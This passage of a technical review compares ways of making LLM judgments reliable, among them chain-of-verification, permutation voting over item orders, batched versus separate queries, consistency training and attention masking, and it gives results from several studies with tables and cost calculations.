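The main tests used Llama 65B, a 2023 model that needed worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting) to follow the format. The easier list task had 56 questions built from the database Wikidata, each asking for people in a given profession who were born in a given city. The harder task had 55 questions built from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films.

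| Method | Wikidata: precision | Wikidata: correct names per question | Wikidata: wrong names per question | Wikipedia categories: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, no checking | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.12 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

Checking greatly reduced the number of wrong names, even in the joint version, where the model could still see its draft. Hiding the draft raised precision further on both tasks, by 0.07 on Wikidata and 0.06 on the Wikipedia categories. Separating the questions made no consistent difference, as precision fell by 0.04 on one task and rose by 0.01 on the other.

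These differences come from very few names. Over all 56 Wikidata questions, the two-step lists contained about 21 correct names and 38 wrong ones, and the factored lists contained about 21 correct and 44 wrong, a difference of only six names. The joint lists had about 23 correct and 55 wrong, which is a larger difference, but much of it could still be due to chance. On the category lists, the paper gives the two-step version an average of 0.50 correct names and 0.52 wrong ones. Those averages imply a precision of about 0.49, but the reported precision is 0.21, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

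Hiding the draft helped on both list tasks in these tests. Hiding the questions and answers from each other as well produced no reliable further gain, but the tests were too small to rule out a modest gain or loss.

All the versions also lost some correct names. On Wikidata, the two-step version removed more than three quarters of the wrong names and about a third of the correct ones. That trade-off suits someone who will rely on every entry, but it may not suit a code reviewer, who can dismiss a false alarm in seconds but might never find a missed bug.

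On two other tasks, the researchers compared only the joint and factored versions. MultiSpanQA has 418 questions with several short answers each, such as who invented the printing press and when. F1, which combines precision with the share of correct answers found, rose from 0.39 without checking to 0.46 with the joint version and 0.48 with the factored one. Both versions had a precision of 0.50, so the factored version scored higher because it found more of the answers. Overall, checking did not reduce the number of correct answers found on this task.

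For biographies, an automatic checker found support in reference texts for 55.9% of stated facts when the model did not check its draft, 60.8% with the joint version and 63.7% with the factored one. The factored version hides both the draft and the other questions, so without a two-step result we can't tell whether hiding the draft or hiding the other questions helped.

The biggest improvement on biographies came from a fourth version, factor+revise, which scored 71.4. It answers each question separately, then uses another prompt to check whether each answer conflicts with the relevant part of the draft. The model sees the draft during this check, but it has already answered the question without it. The biographies contained 12.3 facts on average, down from 16.6 without checking. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives about 8.8 supported facts per biography, down from 9.3, while unsupported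 facts fell by about half, from about 7.3 to 3.5.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared the original lists with the individual checks. Only about 17% of the names on Llama's Wikidata lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. The two tasks are not equally hard, so the list format may not explain the difference. To answer "Where was this person born?", a model has to recall one fact about a named person. To name politicians born in Boston, it has to search its memory for people who fit, which is harder even if the list has only one entry.

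Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (*ListQA*, 2026) found that recalling facts is still the main difficulty. They gave 34 models 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts. Without extended thinking, no model scored above 37% on an F1 measure of correct entries. Scores rose sharply when the prompt included the Wikipedia page with the answer. The models could evidently produce a good list when given the facts, so most of their errors probably did not come from writing one entry after another.

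### Teaching a model to check itself

Chain-of-verification needs several prompts. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) used a method called VeriFY to train models to do something similar within one answer. VeriFY deals with single trivia answers, not lists, but it raises the same question of what text the checking step has access to.

To make a training example, the model first answers a trivia question. A stronger model writes a second question that tests this answer, and the model answers it without its first answer in context. The model then answers the original question again, with the second question and answer in context. A judge model checks whether the two answers to the original question agree. The example ends with the answer if they agree and with a refusal to answer if they conflict.

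The researchers join these steps into one text and train the model on it. The checking answer in the example came from a prompt without the first answer, but the trained model writes both in one sequence, so the first answer is in its context when it checks. The first answer can therefore still influence the check, even though the model was trained on examples of independent checking.

Training on these texts could also teach the model the wrong answers they contain. VeriFY therefore leaves wrong answers in the text but excludes them from the training objective, so the model learns to react to mistakes without learning to make them. On a trivia test, this reduced Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7%, while its correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. A simpler method, which samples several answers and refuses when they disagree, did almost as well on this model, with 11.3%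 wrong and 74.0% correct. On Qwen2.5-7B, VeriFY left 9.8% wrong and 60.9% correct, while the sampling method gave fewer wrong answers (6.9%) but also fewer correct ones (54.9%).

These results show that a model can learn a useful checking routine that runs within a single generation. The researchers did not test the trained model with its first answer hidden, so we don't know whether it would do better that way.

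### Writing claims and searches together

A fact-checking system that uses a search engine has to split an answer into claims, write a search query for each, and compare the results with the claim. Many systems do the first two steps separately. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointCQ*, trained a model to write the claims and their queries together.

The system with the joint step correctly judged whether an answer contained a false claim 74.2% of the time on ANAH, a collection of questions and model-written answers in English and Chinese. FacTool, an earlier system, was correct 71.4% of the time. Performance dropped when the researchers replaced the joint step with separate steps for claims and queries.

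This doesn't prove that writing the two together caused the improvement. The joint step used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 1,800 carefully filtered examples, while the separate steps used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with prompting alone. Training the same model to do the steps separately would have been a fairer comparison.

It also makes sense for a query to depend on its claim, since the query is meant to find evidence about that claim. The result is therefore compatible with the chain-of-verification findings. Dhuliawala and colleagues likewise let the model see the draft while it wrote questions, and hid the draft only while the model answered them. JointCQ writes its claims and queries together, but a different model then judges each claim against search results.

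### Judging the whole list or each entry

JointCQ used both kinds of checking to filter its training examples. To test whether each claim made sense alone, it showed the claim to a judge model without the others. Only 61.8% of claims passed this test at first, compared with over 90% on every other test. If the judge had seen the neighbouring claims, it could have used them to work out what a vague "he" or "the company" meant, and passed claims that would be useless alone. But the judge had to see the full set to check whether the claims covered everything in the answer.

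Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had the same problem when scoring lists. They found that a judge's verdict on a whole list agreed poorly with human judgments, and that the judge tended to accept a list if most entries looked plausible. They therefore paired each entry with the most similar entry in the reference answer, using each reference entry at most once, and had GPT-OSS-120B judge each pair separately. Unpaired entries counted as wrong. This method can also count missing entries because the reference answer is complete.

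A user who asks for the faults in a new program has no such reference. Checking entries one at a time can remove false ones but can't find faults that the list missed. Sun and colleagues found some missed faults by generating a second list. The model wrote one list after seeing only the changed code and another after also seeing related code. The second list alone led to an edit that matched the human one for 25.59% of changes, and the two lists combined did so for 28.00%. The combined lists averaged 7.2 comments, so the researchers removed comments that led to no edit or to the same edit as an earlier comment, and kept at most five. This left 3.1 comments on average and preserved nearly all of the gain.

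## Shuffling the order and combining the answers

A user who doubts one arbitrary order can run the joint query in several orders and combine the answers, a method known as permutation voting. For a fixed list of criteria or items, it works as follows:

1. Choose m different orders.
2. Run the joint query once in each order, in a fresh context every time.
3. Match each answer to its criterion or item by name, since the third score in one run belongs to a different criterion from the third score in the next.
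4. Average the scores, or take the majority if the answers are yes or no. An odd m prevents ties.

If a story scores 4, 3, 3 and 2 for surprise when that criterion comes first, second, third and fourth, its combined score is 3. The user should also check that the model answered in the order requested, because GPT-5.6-Terra did not follow the requested order with the contract statements.

This method needs a list of items before the first call, so it can't be applied directly when the model has to produce the items itself, such as the faults in a program. A user could shuffle the program's files instead, but each run would return a different list of faults, and someone would have to match the entries that describe the same fault before counting votes. The user could also have the model list the faults once, then shuffle that list and ask for a verdict on each entry, but this can't recover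 faults missing from the first list.

### Random or balanced orders

Four criteria have 24 possible orders. With eight calls, a user can draw eight orders at random or use the balanced cyclic design described earlier, which takes the four rotations of the list and the four rotations of its reverse. The balanced design puts each criterion first exactly twice. In eight random orders, a given criterion comes first twice on average, but has a 10% chance of never coming first and an 11% chance of coming first at least four times.

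Suppose the judge adds 0.4 points to whichever criterion it scores first. The balanced design raises every criterion's average by 0.1, so comparisons between criteria are unaffected. With random orders, a criterion that never comes first gains nothing, and one that comes first four times gains 0.2. The error is usually smaller and shrinks as the number of orders grows.

The balanced design cancels the effect of a criterion's slot but not of the criterion before it. If the main worry is anchoring on the previous score, the four orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB work better, because each criterion appears once in each slot and once directly after each of the others.

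Xu and colleagues compared balanced orders of the criteria, random orders, and one fixed order repeated, using the same number of calls for each method (eight per summary or twelve per story). For each of the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, they averaged the scores over the calls and measured the correlation between these averages and human scores.

Balanced and random orders differed by at most 0.02 in correlation, and random orders scored slightly higher in three combinations. Balanced orders scored higher than the repeated fixed order in all twelve combinations, but the difference was statistically detectable in only six. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, from 0.201 to 0.290. Qwen3.5-27B gained less than 0.01 on either dataset. One of its average scores had shifted by 0.79 points with the order, but a shift that affects all texts alike barely changes a correlation.

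The fixed order was a weak baseline. The judges ran at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), so eight calls with the same prompt return nearly the same scores. The test therefore compares the average of eight varied answers with something close to a single answer. Averaging varied answers can improve a correlation even if the judges don't favour any slot.

It is unclear how many orders are enough for criteria, because Xu and colleagues varied the number only in a separate experiment on the order of the answer options, where the judge gives one score per call. In that experiment, three orders produced 70% of the improvement from ten balanced orders, and five produced 87%. Repeating one order ten times produced 8%.

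### Shuffling against asking again

A fairer test lets the repeated answers vary too. Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, ran three models at temperature 1, so the same prompt could produce different answers. The models scored 30 passages per prompt for relevance to a search query, and the researchers averaged 15 scores for each passage. In one condition all 15 calls were identical, and in the other the passages came in a new random order each time.

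The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. The area is high when relevant passages score higher than irrelevant ones. In each cell, the first figure is for identical calls and the second is for shuffled calls.

| Collection | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal search | 45, 45 | 27, 32 | 37, 38 |
| TREC DL-19 (web search) | 55, 58 | 35, 41 | 44, 53 |
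| TREC Covid | 78, 80 | 69, 74 | 74, 77 |

Shuffling did better in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other. The number of calls was the same, so varying the order added to the benefit of asking repeatedly.

Without averaging, shuffling lowered GPT-4o's score on DL-19, from 46 with one call in the original order to 37 with one shuffled call. The original order came from a search engine that puts the passages most likely to be relevant first, so a judge that favours early passages will often be right by luck. A single shuffle removes that help, and only averaging over several shuffled calls makes up for it.

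Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, show that shuffling can improve a vote without making individual answers more accurate. They asked Qwen3.5-4B to sort lists of 16 words, 16 times each, and took the most common answer for each list. Shuffling the input words between calls raised the share of lists where this answer was right from 57.4% to 78.5%, while the accuracy of single calls stayed the same. The wrong answers became more varied, so a wrong answer won the vote less often.

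This mechanism can't help with yes/no verdicts, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer. On 768 new multiple-choice questions, shuffling raised accuracy by 0.26 points, a gain indistinguishable from zero. On new word lists, raising the temperature worked at least as well as shuffling.

### Voting over a batch of items

In *BatchPrompt*, Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024) proposed permutation voting to make large batches accurate. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three tasks with about 300 items each, including BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage.

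GPT-4 answered 90.6% of the BoolQ questions correctly when it saw them one at a time. With 64 questions per prompt, its accuracy was 72.8% with one order and 86.3% after a vote over nine orders. With 32 per prompt, voting raised it from 87.8% to 90.9%, which is one question better than asking separately. GPT-3.5 improved more than GPT-4 with 32 questions per prompt, from 70.0% with one order to 81.0% with seven, but it fell back to 77.8% with nine and stayed well below the 86.8% it reached on separate questions. Lin and colleagues explain that wrong answers accumulate too, so if the model gets a question wrong in most orders, more votes make the wrong result more certain.

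Running a batch in nine orders can use more input tokens than separate queries, since the model reads every passage nine times. The researchers therefore had the model mark each answer as "confident" or "not confident" and dropped a question from later rounds once it received the same confident answer twice in a row. About 80% of questions finished within two rounds. With batches of 32 and at most five rounds, GPT-4 reached 90.9% accuracy on BoolQ with 27.4% of the input tokens that separate queries used.

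These results concern average accuracy, but Xie and Alanwar measured how voting affects individual decisions. They randomly divided their 2,000 items into batches of 25 in two different ways, and had the five smaller models judge every batch in nine orders. They then compared each item's majority verdicts under the two divisions. The ranges below cover all five models on the harm and grading tasks.

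| Orders per batch | Decisions that differ between the partitions (%) | Share of the original flips that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0–21.9 | 100 |
| 3 | 8.4–16.1 | 71–76 |
| 5 | 7.6–13.7 | 60–69 |
| 9 | 6.6–12.4 | 52–60 |

Making nine calls instead of one still leaves more than half of the flips. Under Xie and Alanwar's threshold model, an estimated 4.5% to 8.9% of decisions would still differ even with an unlimited number of orders.

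### Why the flips fall so slowly

One reason is that reordering a batch does not change which items are in it. If f is the score or verdict that an item receives, the variance of its average over m orders, from one batch to another, is

variance = (effect of membership) + (effects of order and slot) / m

Using more orders shrinks the second term, which includes any interaction between slot and membership, but does not change the first. In these runs, membership accounted for 11% to 22% of the context's variance.

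The other reason is that the number of flips grows roughly with the square root of the variance. A new context typically moves an item's hidden score by about one standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Only items within roughly that distance of the cut-off are likely to change sides, and their number grows in proportion to the distance. In the earlier figures for a cut-off at the median, ten times the variance (10% instead of 1%) caused only about three times the flips (14.4% instead of 4.5%). Halving the flips therefore requires cutting the variance to about a quarter.

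As an example that combines the two reasons, suppose the items' own differences have a variance of 0.90 and the context has a variance of 0.10, of which membership contributes 0.017. If v is the context variance left after averaging the scores, the flip rate at the median is arccos(0.90 / (0.90 + v)) / π.

| Procedure | Context variance left (v) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.100 | 14.4 |
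| Nine orders, if membership had no effect | 0.011 | 5.0 |
| Nine orders | 0.026 | 7.6 |
| Unlimited orders | 0.017 | 6.1 |

Combining the answers from nine orders removes almost three quarters of the context variance but only about half of the flips. Adding more orders beyond that helps little.

A majority vote does slightly worse than averaging, because it ignores how far each score lies from the cut-off. If membership had no effect, nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of the flips after a vote and 34% to 37% after averaging the scores, according to the threshold model. In practice, the choice between them made little difference. When Xie and Alanwar averaged the models' probabilities over nine orders, 49% to 60% of the flips remained.

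### Voting over different batches

Redrawing the batches for every call also averages out the effect of which items share a batch, without requiring more calls. Korikov and colleagues compared this with shuffling inside fixed batches. Over 15 calls, redrawing gave better results in 12 of 18 comparisons, equal in five and worse in one, with differences of at most 3 points. Their fixed batches were consecutive stretches of the search engine's ranking, so redrawing also gave each batch a better mix of strong and weak passages, which may explain part of the gain.

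Xie and Alanwar had each item judged in fifteen random batches and compared the majority verdict with the verdict from a separate query. The two verdicts differed on 8.4% to 17.8% of items, down from 10.9% to 19.8% with a single batch. Going from nine to fifteen batches changed the majority vote's disagreement rates by at most 0.7 points, so adding more batches would hardly help.

Voting removes the variation around a model's usual batched verdict, but that verdict may differ from the one the model gives when it judges the item alone. Suppose a model flags a comment when judging it alone but flags it in only 20% of batches. A single batch then disagrees with the separate query 80% of the time, and the majority vote of fifteen batches disagrees more than 99% of the time.

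Part of the disagreement arises because a model can be stricter or more lenient in batches than in separate queries. Xie and Alanwar corrected for this by moving the cut-off so that both methods gave the same number of positive decisions. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the disagreement fell only from 12.6% to 10.4%, so most of it came from differences on particular items rather than from a change in the model's overall strictness.

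When the majority vote over fifteen batches disagreed with the separate query, the vote matched the human label more often than the query did in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Voting over batches can be a reasonable way to judge, but it doesn't reproduce what the model would have decided about each item alone.

### Disagreement between orders as a warning

The separate runs also show how often the answers agree, which the combined answer leaves out. If a comment is flagged in all nine orders, the order evidently matters little, but if the runs split five to four, the decision could easily have gone the other way, and a user could send that comment to a person.

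Evidence from related tasks suggests that such disagreement increases with uncertainty. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) reports that GPT-4 and InstructGPT were more sensitive to the order of the options on tasks where they made more errors. *Maya a1* (2026) examines a model that chooses among options without generating text from left to right. The model's answer changed with their order on 53.9% of the questions in the least confident third, 15.8% in the middle third and 7.6% in the most confident third.

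Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, included order sensitivity in a risk score for panels of models that choose the better of two answers. The score also reflects how divided the panel is and how well each judge's confidence fits the other judges' verdicts. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the panel's majority was wrong on 34.3% of all items, but on only 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. When the best of the simpler measures, which did not use order, selected the half, the error rate was 22.2%. Order sensitivity may explain only some of this difference, since the risk score also differed from the simpler measure in other ways.

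Disagreement across orders is stronger evidence of a wrong answer than agreement is of a right one, because a model can make the same mistake in every order. In the *Maya a1* experiment, voting over about four orders raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%, because most errors did not depend on the order.

Verdicts from a few orders can also agree by chance. An item that the model flags in 80% of orders will get the same verdict in all three of three random orders 52% of the time, and in all nine of nine random orders 13% of the time. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of models that handle images as well as text, found that three orders revealed most of the changes that six revealed. To exclude ordinary variation between runs, the audit also subtracts the rate at which answers change when the order stays the same.

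Reordering one batch also doesn't show whether a verdict depends on which other items are in the batch. For 2.5% to 5.2% of Xie and Alanwar's items, the verdict was the same in two orders of one batch but the opposite in two orders of another. A user who saw only one of those batches would have thought the verdict was stable.

The share of orders that give a verdict is not a marginal confidence either. In the earlier two-label example, A had a marginal probability of 0.55 and B had 0.60, but the model answered yes only for the label that came first. A vote over the two orders therefore gives each label one yes and one no. Averaging the model's probabilities over the two orders doesn't recover the marginals. A has 0.55 when it comes first and 0.42 after "B: yes", an average of 0.48, so the user would reject A even though its marginal probability is above 0.5.

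### Training a model to ignore the order

Permutation voting multiplies the cost of every query. Frohmann and colleagues instead trained models to give the same scores in any order. Each training step shows the model the same set of passages in two random orders. If a passage scores s₁ in the first and s₂ in the second, with average s̄, and its target score is t, the model learns to minimize

(s₁ − t)² + λ × [(s₁ − s̄)² + (s₂ − s̄)²] / 2

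averaged over the passages. The first term rewards accurate scores and the second penalizes disagreement between the orders, with λ setting the balance. A passage that scores 0.70 in one order and 0.50 in the other adds 0.01λ to the penalty. Without the first term, a model could satisfy the second by giving every passage the same score.

The researchers tested the result on three uses of such scores. The first is keeping every passage that scores above a cut-off. The second is having another model answer a question from the five highest-scored passages. The third is selecting a preferred and a rejected chatbot response for training another model. The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B. Higher is better for overlap, and lower is better for the other two columns.

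| Method | Overlap of passages kept | Answers that change (%) | Response pairs that change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one order | 0.439 | 22.1 | 87.7 |
| Untrained, average of ten orders | 0.707 | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one order | 0.656 | 17.7 | 86.9 |
| Consistency training, one order | 0.835 | 12.5 | 66.1 |

One call to the model trained for consistency was more stable than the average of ten calls to the untrained one on the first two uses, and slightly less stable on the third. Shuffling the passages during ordinary training also helped, with an overlap of 0.760, so the penalty accounts for only part of the gain. For all twelve base models tested, the penalty made rankings more stable than training on scores averaged over ten orders did.

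Training reduces the effect of order but does not remove it. Two thirds of the response pairs still changed after training, and averaging the trained model's answers over several orders improved stability further. Training also requires access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models do not have.

Unlike permutation voting, this training seems to reduce the effect of membership as well. When the researchers replaced some of the candidate passages, a change the training had not included, the rankings shifted by 0.031, compared with 0.099 after ordinary fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 0.5 means unrelated ones. The models never wrote their own scores, so it is unknown whether the training would also weaken the verdict channel.

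## Asking for each judgment separately

Voting over several orders averages out an order effect, whereas separate queries prevent it, because the model sees no earlier verdicts or neighbouring texts and the text has no position in a list. When the judgments are several scores for one text, separate queries also keep the model from seeing the wording of the other criteria.

The wording of the prompt still matters. When Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B judged single comments in Xie and Alanwar's harm task, renaming the item changed 2.1% of their decisions. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found much larger effects when they asked which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Restructuring the sentence shifted the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Asking the model to answer as an environmental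 activist instead of as the founder shifted them by 85 points, though that arguably changes the question.

Asking for each judgment separately also doesn't remove the model's own leanings. On the same pair of business models, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second 85% of the time. These figures come from a single pair of descriptions, so they show that large differences can occur but not how common they are.

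### Several criteria, together or apart

Camuffo and colleagues also had four OpenAI models score one description of a new venture from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as the team, the finances and the market. The models scored either all ten criteria in one joint query or each criterion in its own query, 30 times per condition. In another condition, the researchers reordered the criteria in the joint query.

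They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each criterion's scores moved. With 30 scores in each condition, this means sorting both sets, pairing the scores from lowest to highest and averaging the gaps. The table gives the number of criteria whose average score shifted significantly and the average distance across all ten criteria.

| Model | Joint or separate: criteria that shifted | Joint or separate: average distance | New order: criteria that shifted | New order: average distance |
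|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 4.3 | 5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9 | 5.0 | 4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6.4 | 10 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 3.5 | 10 | 6.9 |

For the two GPT-5 models, asking separately changed the scores more than twice as much as reordering the criteria did. Much of the change may therefore come from the presence of the other criteria, whatever their order. But the researchers tried only one new order, and another might have had a larger effect. They also had no human scores for the venture, so they couldn't tell which way of asking is better.

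A larger comparison, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by Rao and Callison-Burch, does have human labels. It uses 5,003 judgments from public benchmarks, on texts that include chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made each judgment once in a separate query and once in a joint query with the rest of the rubric. Three judges and nine sets of texts give 27 comparisons of accuracy.

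In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods were reliably within 5 percentage points of each other, and seven were inconclusive. In two of the remaining four, the joint query was about 6 points more accurate, for Luna and Gemini on the learners' essays. In the other two, separate queries were more accurate, by 5.3 points for Luna on one set and 4.5 points for Gemini on another. Only the essay results clearly survived a correction for the number of comparisons, and both judges did poorly on the essays with either method. Luna's separate scores matched the human level only 14.1% of the time and averaged 1.28 levels too low. The joint query reduced that gap to 1.05 levels, so some of its advantage may come from more lenient scoring.

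Individual verdicts changed much more than accuracy did. The joint verdict differed from the separate one on 24.3% of judgments for Luna, 11.6% for Gemini and 22.6% for DeepSeek. Repeating the joint queries for a tenth of the texts changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts, so roughly half of the differences could be ordinary variation between runs. On those texts, the change of method added 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points. The joint and separate runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could also have contributed to the differences.

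### Marking a checklist item by item

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared using one model call for a whole marking guide with using one call for each item on it. The first benchmark, BioTAQ, has 48 answers to biology questions, with between 1 and 22 items to check in each. The second, TwistDNA, has 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a company's software, each scored from 0 to 6.

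The table gives the average distance from the experts' score as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

| Model | BioTAQ: one call | BioTAQ: one call per item | TwistDNA: one call | TwistDNA: one call per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
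| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |

On BioTAQ, separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, though the improvement for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large. On TwistDNA, separate calls increased the error for all five models. Perhaps the steps of an order are hard to judge in isolation because later steps depend on earlier ones.

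The comparison also changes the kind of judgment. In the single call, the model gives one total score, whereas in the separate calls it answers yes or no for each item and software adds up the answers. The model might have performed differently if the single call had asked for a list of yes/no verdicts. All five models are now old, and larger current models may handle long checklists better.

### Time and tokens

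Separate queries can run at the same time, so they need not take longer. Burleigh (2025), in *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation*, had a model score chatbot answers on six qualities, including accuracy, depth and creativity, either all in one call or in six parallel calls, one per quality. The parallel calls reduced the typical waiting time by 38%, because the model generated the scores at the same time instead of one after another.

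Asking for each judgment separately also raised the median input from 807 to 2,751 tokens per answer, and the median output from 518 to 1,270. The model wrote more analysis for each quality when it had only one to consider. Burleigh expected the scores to be at least as good but did not check them.

People usually batch judgments to save on input tokens. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each item takes 150. With prompt caching, a provider stores its processing of the instructions, reuses it in later calls, and can charge a tenth of the normal price for the cached tokens. The table shows the input cost per item in full-price tokens.

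| | Instructions at full price | Instructions from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| One item per query | 2,000 + 150 = 2,150 | 200 + 150 = 350 |
| 25 items per query | 80 + 150 = 230 | 8 + 150 = 158 |

Without a cache, batching cuts the input cost by 89%. But if the separate queries use a cache, an uncached batch saves only 34%, and a cached batch saves 55%.

Xie and Alanwar give the general rule. If the instructions take S tokens, each batch has k items and cached tokens are billed at a fraction c of the full price, a separate query with a cache costs (c − 1/k) × S tokens more per item than an uncached batch, or 120 tokens more in this example. The separate query is cheaper when c is below 1/k, which at a tenth of the full price means batches of fewer than ten items. An uncached batch of five costs 550 tokens per item, compared with 350 for a separate query with a cache. People who run a model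 on their own hardware can reuse the instructions with almost no extra computation, so a separate query takes the equivalent of about 150 tokens.

The cache works only if all the shared text, including the request for a verdict, comes before the item. Commercial providers also require a minimum length of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so 2,000 tokens of instructions would be too short for some models. The calculation also leaves out any charge for writing the instructions to the cache.

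Most importantly, it leaves out output tokens. Rao and Callison-Burch found that these made up 56% to 79% of the cost of separate queries, mainly because their judges reasoned before answering. A judge has to reason about every criterion either way, so asking separately took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna and 1.79 times as much for Gemini. The ratio for DeepSeek was 1.23, but a change in the companies that served the model probably distorted that figure. At DeepSeek's list prices, it would have been 1.56.

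They could probably have saved more. Their separate prompts put the criterion before the essay, so Luna's cache covered little more than the fixed instructions, and they paid for the same essay again with every criterion. If the essay came first and the criterion last, the calls could share the essay too, as long as the shared part is long enough to cache.

### When a joint query is the better choice

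Pipal and colleagues varied the number of texts per call and the number of variables across 960,000 classifications. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, most current models could handle up to ten variables in batches of 25 to 100 texts, which cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

Seeing several texts together can also help a judge, because it can compare them to decide what deserves a middling score instead of relying on the written scale alone. BatchEval, a method by Yuan and colleagues (2024), deliberately uses comparisons within a batch. This suits a user who wants to rank the texts in that batch. It is less suitable for applying a pass mark, because each text's score depends partly on the other texts in the batch.

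Some judgments also have to be consistent with each other. If a model estimates how a company divides its budget among three projects, separate queries might return 50%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. A model asked separate yes/no questions might answer that a patient had a severe side effect but also that the patient had no side effects. The experiment with related forecasts showed that models give inconsistent answers much more often when they cannot see their earlier ones.

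Camuffo and colleagues recommend asking about each criterion separately when the criteria should be independent. When the criteria depend on each other, the researcher should state the dependence and ask for them in one structured answer. Software can then reject an answer that breaks a rule and query the model again. This check is useful for joint queries too, because a model can contradict its earlier answers even when they are in its context.

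With separate queries, the user has to repair contradictions afterwards. The budget shares can be divided by 1.2, giving about 42%, 33% and 25%. For yes/no answers, the user can choose the likeliest combination that the rules allow. Suppose the model gives "side effect" a probability of 0.48 and "severe side effect" 0.55. Taken separately, these give no and yes, which is impossible. If the two probabilities are multiplied as though they were independent, the permitted combinations compare as follows:

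- **A severe side effect:** 0.48 × 0.55 = 0.264
- **A side effect that is not severe:** 0.48 × 0.45 = 0.216
- **No side effect:** 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.234

The repaired answer, a severe side effect, is consistent, but the calculation behind it treats the two facts as unrelated when one implies the other. A joint query at least gives the model a chance to use that relationship.

### Is the separate verdict the right one?

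Xie and Alanwar recommend reporting how often a batched verdict agrees with the verdict from a separate query. This shows how often batching changes the verdict, but not whether it makes the verdict worse.

When the majority vote over fifteen batches disagreed with the separate verdict, the majority vote was right more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. In one of these four, it was right on 83% of the disputed items. In the other six combinations, it was right on at most half of them.

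Separate verdicts disagreed with the majority from thirteen batches about as often as verdicts from one further batch did. The rates were 10.4% and 11.0% of items, after the researchers adjusted the cut-offs so that every method gave the same number of positive decisions. Rewording the separate prompt also changed how often its verdicts disagreed with the fifteen-batch majority. Depending on the model and task, the change ranged from a 4.5-point decrease to a 1.7-point increase.

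Separate queries are useful because they remove an arbitrary influence on each judgment, even though they often don't improve accuracy. Two students who write the same answer should get the same grade, whatever other answers are being graded. A separate query for each answer, with greedy decoding, ensures this apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. If the grade is wrong, the teacher can correct the marking guide without wondering whether another student's answer caused the mistake.

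### Isolation within one call

A model can also process many items together without letting one affect the judgment of another. Normally, a model can attend to all the earlier text, but an attention mask can block part of it, so that the model uses only the shared instructions and an item's own text when judging that item. The model still processes the instructions only once, as in a batch.

Xie and Alanwar point out that the verdicts need the same mask as the items, because interference returns if a verdict is generated with access to all the items or to earlier verdicts. Several existing designs isolate the inputs from one another but generate the text that follows with access to all of them.

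Token numbering can also reveal an item's place in the list. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 150 per item, the first item would begin at token 2,001 and the second at 2,151. Both must instead be numbered from 2,001. The items also need labels that don't show their order, as "item 12" would. Glavas and colleagues (2026) use masks of this general kind for parallel decoding, in which a model writes several answers at once, and LinkedIn's tagging system uses the same principle.

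*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement, used in a family of models that choose among given answers without writing any text. When a request contains several questions about one text, the software puts each question in a separate sequence with its own copy of the text, and the model processes the sequences in parallel, so no question can affect another. The 27-billion-parameter version typically answers in 93 milliseconds on one graphics card. As with the models in *JevBench*, only the questions are separated. If the text contains several comments, the model still reads them together.

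Processing a separate copy of the text for each question takes extra computation. In a quarter of GLiDE's layers, tokens can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, so how it processes the text depends on the question that follows. GLiDE therefore can't simply reuse a cached copy from another question, as an ordinary language model can.

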